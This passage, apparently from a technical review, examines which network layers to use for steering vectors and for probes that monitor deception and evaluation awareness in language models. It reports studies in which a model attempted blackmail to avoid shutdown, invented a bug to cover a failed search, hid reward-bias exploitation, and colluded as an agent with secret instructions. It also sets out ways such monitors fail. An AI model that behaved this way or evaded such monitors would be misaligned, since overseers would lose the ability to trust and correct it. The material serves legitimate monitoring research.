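Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, found similar variation with two other kinds of steering vector, function vectors and task vectors, in up to 36 models from 14 families. Both are meant to replace the worked examples in a prompt, for instance when the task is to name a country's capital. Even with the best layer and settings for each case, function vectors reached 90% of the accuracy of five worked examples in only 52% of model–task combinations, and task vectors did so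 in 35%.

The best layer varied widely between models and tasks, and some models didn't respond to steering at any layer. Da Silva and colleagues also compared the models' layer counts, attention head counts and other design features, but found no pattern that explained the failures. These tasks are quite different from refusal, but the results show that a depth rule can fail because a method doesn't work well at any layer of a particular model, not only because the rule picks the wrong layer.

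Some steering studies don't search for a layer. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, steered seven models at 75% of their depth, from layer 12 in the smallest to layer 60 in the largest. This kept the depth fraction constant while they compared steering methods, but it doesn't test the proportional rule.

### What fine-tuning changes

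If post-training mostly changes the layers near the output, the behaviours it adds might be output-anchored, even if most concepts are proportional. In *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, Billa (2026) measured where fine-tuning (training an existing model further on new data or a new objective) changes a model. Billa did 240 fine-tuning runs across 15 models and compared the models' vectors before and after training, usually at seven depths between 10% and 100%. The distance measure ignores rotations, so the same information in rotated coordinates doesn't count as a change.

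In 189 of 190 standard runs, the change increased towards the output. Billa froze the lower half of the network in 38 runs, which guaranteed this pattern, and used lower learning rates for the earlier layers in another 38, which encouraged it. But the same pattern appeared in 113 of the remaining 114 runs, so these settings can't explain it.

Later layers are also closer to where training measures the error, and they may simply receive larger updates. To test this, Billa rescaled the updates after every training step so that each layer's weights changed by the same proportion, 0.1% of their size. The direction of each update stayed the same. For models trained to predict the next word, the slopes were as follows (a positive slope means more change towards the output):

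| Model | Attention and MLP within a layer | Standard slope | Slope with equal updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | One after the other | 0.208 | 0.296 |
| GPT-2 medium | One after the other | 0.513 | 0.605 |
| CodeGen-350M | In parallel | 0.272 | 0.160 |
| Pythia-160M | In parallel | 0.131 | 0.000 |
| OPT-1.3B | One after the other | 0.18–0.22 | 0.099 |
| Pythia-1.4B | In parallel | 0.13–0.17 | 0.265 |

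The standard slopes for the last two models are ranges across their families. Larger updates seem to explain the whole slope in the smallest Pythia model, but not in the others. The result also depended on the training objective. Contrastive objectives train a model to give similar vectors to different versions of the same text. With equal updates, the slope stayed positive in only two of eight contrastive runs on next-word models.

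With the updates equalised, changes can still accumulate with depth even if every layer contributes equally, because each layer adds to the residual stream. A rising curve therefore doesn't show that the late layers learned most of the new behaviour. Accumulation doesn't always produce a rising curve, though, since some slopes disappeared in the control.

Billa's results for two BERT models hint that the change stays within a fixed number of layers from the output as models get deeper. On average, the last layer accounted for 41% of the total change across the seven depths in the 12-layer model and 57% in the 24-layer one. If the pattern of change had stretched in proportion to the model's depth, the two shares should have been about the same. But the models also differ in width, and none of the 240 runs used instruction tuning or reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual methods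 of teaching a model to refuse.

Direct evidence on refusal points towards the middle of the network. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compares models before and after post-training and reports that the best layer for the refusal direction was the same in both: layer 11 in Llama 3.1 8B, layer 13 in Qwen1.5 0.5B and layer 23 in Gemma 2 9B. Sinii and colleagues likewise found that reasoning vectors trained in a base model kept 55 to 94% of their benefit in its instruction-tuned version. Post-training may therefore reuse a distinction that the base model already makes in its middle layers. However, the search for the refusal direction followed the method of Arditi and colleagues, which excludes the last fifth of the layers. If the search kept that exclusion, it couldn't have detected anything that post-training added there.

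Late layers seem to influence how a refusal is worded. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) separates two components of refusal in the 42-layer Gemma 2 9B. One affects behaviour from layer 9, the other only from layer 20. Intervening on the later component at layer 31 changed first-person refusals into impersonal warnings that a request was dangerous.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) studies a different kind of refusal, in which Qwen3 1.7B declines to answer a question it might get wrong. A probe beat the baseline by the most at layer 28, the end of the network. When the researcher converted the probe's direction into vocabulary scores, the ten highest-scoring tokens were all versions of "as", a common opening for the model's refusals. The probe had evidently detected the model preparing to output a phrase rather than a general representation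 of what the model knows.

These results suggest that refusal has a part in the middle layers that distinguishes between requests and a later part that prepares the wording. In deeper models, the middle part might stay at the same share of depth while the later part stays near the output, as in the mixed rule. Testing this would require locating both parts separately in models of at least three depths from the same family, and including the last layers in the search.

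## Choosing a layer to monitor for deception and evaluation awareness

A monitor only has to read a vector, so its best layer may differ from the best layer for steering. Two obvious things to monitor are deception and evaluation awareness, which is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, its test results are weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

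### The best layers for evaluation awareness

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, trained probes at all 80 layers of Llama 3.3 70B. They came to prefer a training set of 203 entries, such as the question "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM eval process?" answered once with "(A) Yes" and once with "(B) No". At each layer, they took the difference between the mean activations for the two kinds of answer as the probe's direction. They scored a new prompt by averaging the probe's output over all its tokens.

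Layer 23 was chosen because it had the highest area under the ROC curve (AUROC), 0.816, on 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, half of them tests and half real requests. A random direction scored 0.517, and prompt length alone scored 0.584.

With five other training sets, the best layer was again usually 23 or 24, but for one set it was layer 71, with an AUROC of 0.642. This mainly shows that the best layer depends on the training data. Nguyen and colleagues took the low score as a sign that late layers encode evaluation awareness less clearly, but no other layer scored higher with that training set.

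Two later studies used the same 203 entries and the same test prompts on other models. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, covered 15 models, and Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, covered 11. Manek reports the best layer as a depth fraction, which we can convert to layer numbers and set beside the Llama 3.3 result:

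| Model | Layers | Best layer | Depth fraction | Layers from the output | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 24 | 8 | 0.33 | 16 | 0.711 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28 | 27 | 0.96 | 1 | 0.791 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 36 | 35 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.792 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 28 | about 16 | 0.56 | 12 | 0.690 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 48 | 1 | 0.02 | 47 | 0.754 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 64 | 2 | 0.03 | 62 | 0.730 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 26 | 23 | 0.89 | 3 | 0.756 |
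| Gemma 2 9B | 42 | 41 | 0.98 | 1 | 0.660 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 46 | 14 | 0.30 | 32 | 0.586 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | 6 | 0.38 | 10 | 0.873 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 | 12 | 0.43 | 16 | 0.694 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80 | 23 | 0.29 | 57 | 0.816 |

No single rule fits all the models. Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 7B both have 28 layers, so any rule based on depth predicts the same layer for both, yet their best layers are about 11 layers apart. In three models, with 28, 36 and 42 layers, the best layer is one from the end, but in the two largest Qwen models it is almost at the input. Someone who tested only the first three could have concluded that the best layer is always a fixed distance from the output.

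The Llama models are more orderly. Given layer 12 in the 28-layer model, the input-anchored rule predicts layer 12 in the 80-layer model, the proportional rule predicts layer 34, and the output-anchored rule predicts layer 64. The observed layer was 23, halfway between the input-anchored and proportional predictions.

Manek concludes that evaluation awareness becomes readable earlier as Qwen and Gemma models grow, but the earliest peaks are suspect. Manek counts layers from 1 and reads each vector before that layer's attention, so layer 1 of Qwen 2.5 14B should hold plain token vectors. The probe's direction comes from the answer letters, and at that depth the vector for "A" is the same whatever the question was. The direction can therefore only be the difference between the vectors for "A" and "B", and its score of 0.754 must come from which tokens the test prompts contain. Even if the numbering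 is off by one, the vectors have passed through only one layer.

The scoring also makes chance peaks more likely. Chaudhary and colleagues measure how far a probe's AUROC is from 0.5 in either direction, and Manek likewise treats the sign as arbitrary, so a probe that ranks real requests as more test-like than tests can count as a success.

Chaudhary and colleagues found that the best layers were mostly in the early-to-middle part of the network, except in Gemma 3 27B, where the best was layer 3. They left the Qwen models out of their main analysis because these models had unusual curves and may have seen some benchmarks in training. Manek tested whether the models had memorised this benchmark and found no sign that they had. Excluding Qwen makes the pattern look more regular, because Qwen doesn't fit it.

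In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026), the median best layer across 35 models was 46% of the way through the network. That median doesn't by itself support a proportional rule, because peaks scattered over the whole network will also have a median near the middle. Manek's 11 models, for example, have a median of 43%, with individual values from 2% to 98%.

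### Accuracy on unlike data

Knowing the best layer is of little use if the probe detects the wrong thing. Most training sets take their test prompts from benchmarks, which have rigid formats such as multiple choice, and their real requests from free-form chats, so a probe can separate the two by format alone.

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested for this in the 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B. The standard probes learned to separate benchmark questions from ordinary chat requests. Devbunova then tried them on chat requests rewritten as benchmark questions, and on the opening lines of dialogues from a benchmark called MuTual. A second group of probes trained on all four kinds of prompt, so that format no longer gave away the label. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each group flagged as tests, as a range over layers 8, 16, 24, 30 and 31:

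| Prompts | Correct label | Standard probes | Probes trained on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Test | 98.8–99.8 | 97.7–99.0 |
| Dialogue openings from a benchmark | Test | 0 | 98.6–100 |
| Chat requests | Real | 0 | 0 |
| Chat requests rewritten as benchmark questions | Real | 94.3–94.6 | 4.8–7.2 |

The choice of layer hardly matters here. At every layer, the standard probes were almost perfect on the kinds of prompt they were trained on, but wrong about nearly all the rewritten requests. Changing the training data fixed this problem.

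The second group of probes may still not detect evaluation awareness. Devbunova tested them on prompts from the same four sources as their training data. The opening line of an everyday dialogue from MuTual gives no hint that it belongs to a test, so the probes may have learned only to recognise MuTual. On 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, neither group flagged anything as a test.

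Nayan and colleagues found that some of the signal survives rewording. They trained probes on prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset and tested them on rewritten versions of other prompts from the same dataset. The AUROC stayed at 0.98 or higher, even where the rewriting had pushed the model's accuracy below chance when it was asked whether it was being tested. The probes therefore can't depend on exact phrasing, but all the prompts came from one benchmark, so the probes could still depend on the prompts' topics.

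The best layer also depends on which tokens the probe reads. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) built directions from 16 pairs of prompts that told the model it was talking either to a real user or to an AI evaluator. In all six models, these directions separated real chats from prompts in MASK, an honesty benchmark, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. When they used only the last token, the AUROC for Nemotron-49B was about 0.8 in the earliest layers and then fell to chance. When they averaged over all the tokens, its middle layers could separate the prompts too.

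The AUROC was below 0.5 in several layers, especially in the Olmo models. A monitor at one of those layers would tend to flag real users as tests. The 0.7 figure is also slightly optimistic, because it comes from whichever layer did best on the test prompts, and nobody could have picked that layer in advance.

Deception probes also perform worse on unfamiliar data. *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (Molinari and Bettineschi, 2026) studied groups of four AI agents in which two had secret instructions to work against the shared task. Averaged over four models, probes trained on labelled examples reached an AUROC of 0.993 on held-out scenarios of a similar kind, but 0.729 on scenarios where the agents had different roles, such as a developer and three reviewers. Part of the drop may have occurred because the second kind of scenario provided one observation per agent instead of three.

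Molinari and Bettineschi also applied the Jacobian lens to DeepSeek-V4-Flash just before each agent's reply. They chose to read layers 19 to 38 based on the lens's general behaviour, such as whether its top word persisted from token to token, and not on its accuracy at detecting collusion. Words for misrepresentation, concealment or remorse appeared for 86 of 100 colluding agents, but also for 33 of the same 100 agents when they were given honest instructions, which is a high rate of false alarms.

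Some of the difference could reflect the secret instructions in the colluding agents' prompts. Words for remorse are harder to explain that way, and they were much more specific to collusion, appearing for 51 colluding agents and 3 honest ones.

### "Fake" and "fictional" in the middle layers

In alignment tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues found words related to evaluation awareness using the Jacobian lens, which needed no training on labelled prompts. In one test, the model acts as an assistant with access to a company's email. It reads that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. Before the model had written anything, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt, and "leverage" when the model reached the emails about the affair.

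To test whether the recognition affected behaviour, Gurnee and colleagues removed the lens directions for 28 tokens, such as "fake", "scenario" and "simulation", at every text position and throughout the middle layers, from 38% to 92% of depth. The share of responses in which the model called the situation a test in its reasoning fell from 71% to 3%. Blackmail attempts rose from 0 of 180 to 13 of 180. In most of the other responses the model still refused on ethical grounds, so recognising the test was only one reason for its good behaviour.

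The experiment shows that somewhere in the middle range, the recognition can be read as words and affects what the model does. It can't locate the recognition more precisely, because Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions from all those layers at once. It also doesn't rule out earlier layers, where the lens shows mostly noise. The best probe for evaluation awareness in Llama 3.3 70B was at 29% of depth, which is before the middle range begins in Sonnet.

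Gurnee and colleagues also turned the lens into a simple monitor for Claude Opus 4.6. Its score was the average log-probability of "fictional" and "simulation" minus that of a hundred unrelated words, averaged over the middle layers. When they rewrote test prompts to look more like real use, the score fell in all eleven sets of tests. However, only ten of sixteen evaluations scored higher than ordinary conversations with Claude. They point out that "fictional" may also appear when a user is just discussing a novel.

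The Jacobian lens also picked up signs of deception. When Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some code and inserted an invented one, the lens showed "fake" at the word "add", before the model had written anything about deception. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues studied a model trained to hide that it was exploiting biases in its reward system. On ordinary questions, the Jacobian lens showed "reward" and "bias" in the middle layers, while the logit lens showed neither at the same positions. A monitor could therefore read a good layer and still miss the concept because it uses the wrong lens.

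Two studies that Gurnee and colleagues cite suggest that someone reading a monitor could also mistake another person's emotion for the assistant's. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the same directions represent an emotion whether it belongs to the user, a third person or the assistant. Lu and colleagues found that models represent the assistant's persona using much the same mechanisms as they do for other characters. A probe for desperation might therefore respond to a desperate person in the text, and choosing a different layer may not prevent this.

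### Rebuilding a probe for an 80-layer model

Suppose a deception probe works well at layer 20 of a 32-layer model, and we need one for an 80-layer model. Counting from the input gives layer 20, keeping the same proportional depth gives layer 50, and counting back from the output gives layer 68. Proportional depth has worked best for several other features, but the results for evaluation awareness are too scattered to justify using layer 50 without testing other layers.

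We should therefore test every layer from 20 to 68. This takes little extra compute, because a single run of the model produces the vectors at all its layers. If each vector has 8,192 entries of two bytes, saving one vector per layer for 10,000 texts takes about 8 GB for these 49 layers and 13 GB for all 80. We might as well include the layers at the ends, since several of Manek's probes did best there.

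Each layer needs a new probe. The old direction may not have the right number of entries. A learned map between the two models could translate it, but we would have to train and check the map too. Given what happened in Nemotron, we should also compare reading the last token with averaging over tokens.

Training accuracy is useless for choosing between layers. A linear probe with 8,192 weights and a threshold can fit any labels on up to 8,193 examples, unless the examples are arranged in a special way. With a few thousand training texts, a flexible enough probe could reach 100% accuracy at every layer.

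Held-out texts of the same kind are better, but they share the training data's flaws. In Devbunova's experiment, the standard probe with the best score on benchmark questions was at layer 8, with 99.8%, and it was wrong about 94.3% of the rewritten requests. We need to choose the layer on data of another kind. If the training texts are short statements that someone instructed the model to lie about, for instance, the selection texts could be long conversations in which a model hides a mistake. Some invented results show how the choice can change:

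| Layer in the 80-layer model | AUROC, same kind of text | AUROC, another kind of text |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| 35 | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| 50 | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| 68 | 0.98 | 0.71 |

Layer 20 scores highest on familiar text but lowest of the four on unfamiliar text. The difference between layers 35 and 50 is too small to matter, because with 100 deceptive and 100 honest texts, an AUROC of 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.03. If the layers in between score about the same, any of them would do, and one in the middle of that range is a sensible choice. The top score will be slightly inflated because we picked the highest of many, so the final estimate of accuracy has to come from a third kind of text that we didn't use to choose the layer.

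If probes at every layer do badly on the second kind of text, the problem is probably the training data. Searching more layers wouldn't have improved Devbunova's standard probes.

The best-scoring layer is also suspect if it is near either end of the network. An early-layer probe may rely on surface cues, flagging an honest report about fraud because it contains "fake" and "concealed", and missing a lie told in neutral words. Good ways to check for this are to test the probe on honest texts about deception and to compare it with a baseline that uses only the token vectors.

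A probe near the output may miss an intention that the model won't express for several sentences, because the layers there mostly represent the next word. If the training examples are openly deceptive sentences, the probe can still score well by detecting words that the model is about to write. To check for this, we can test the probe at the end of the prompt, or while the model is writing harmless text that leads up to a deceptive act.

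It is also worth comparing the best single layer with a probe that combines several. The closest comparison comes from *LLM Microscope* (Liu, Jain and colleagues, 2025), which predicted whether a model's answer to a trivia question was correct. One classifier used logit-lens measurements from all the layers, such as how uncertain each layer's prediction was. The other used the full vector at the best single layer. Their accuracies were:

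| Model | All layers, lens measurements | Best single layer, full vector |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.782 | 0.759 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.779 | 0.679 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.776 | 0.702 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.774 | 0.785 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.751 | 0.782 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.729 | 0.749 |

Combining layers worked better in the three Llama models and worse in the other three. The two classifiers also had different kinds of input, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using more layers. Giving a wrong answer also isn't the same as deceiving. Still, these results give no reason to assume that a combined probe will be better.

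Joining the vectors from layers 20, 35, 50 and 68 of our 80-layer model would give the probe 32,768 weights and make overfitting easier. A safer way to combine them is to train a probe at each layer, put the scores on a common scale and average them. The average doesn't depend completely on one layer being right, but an early probe that responds to topic words can make it worse, so we should prefer it only if it beats the best single layer on the unfamiliar text.

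A monitor with a good AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms in deployment, because the behaviour we want to catch may be very rare. In about 94,000 positions from transcripts of Opus 4.6, a separate method that Gurnee and colleagues used for comparison flagged only 198 as showing unspoken evaluation awareness. If those flags are correct, a monitor that catches 90% of such cases and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would raise about 178 correct alarms and 4,690 false ones. When two layers have similar AUROCs, it makes sense to choose the one that catches more cases at an acceptable false-alarm rate.

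We have to repeat some of this work when the model changes. Heidari and colleagues compared directions for evaluation awareness at four stages of training in two Olmo models. The direction changed considerably between the base model and the first round of fine-tuning, with cosine similarities of 0.72 in the 7B model and 0.83 in the 32B model. Across the later stages, the cosines were at least 0.998. A probe trained on the base model would therefore need retraining after the first round. One trained after that round might keep working, but we would still have to check its threshold.
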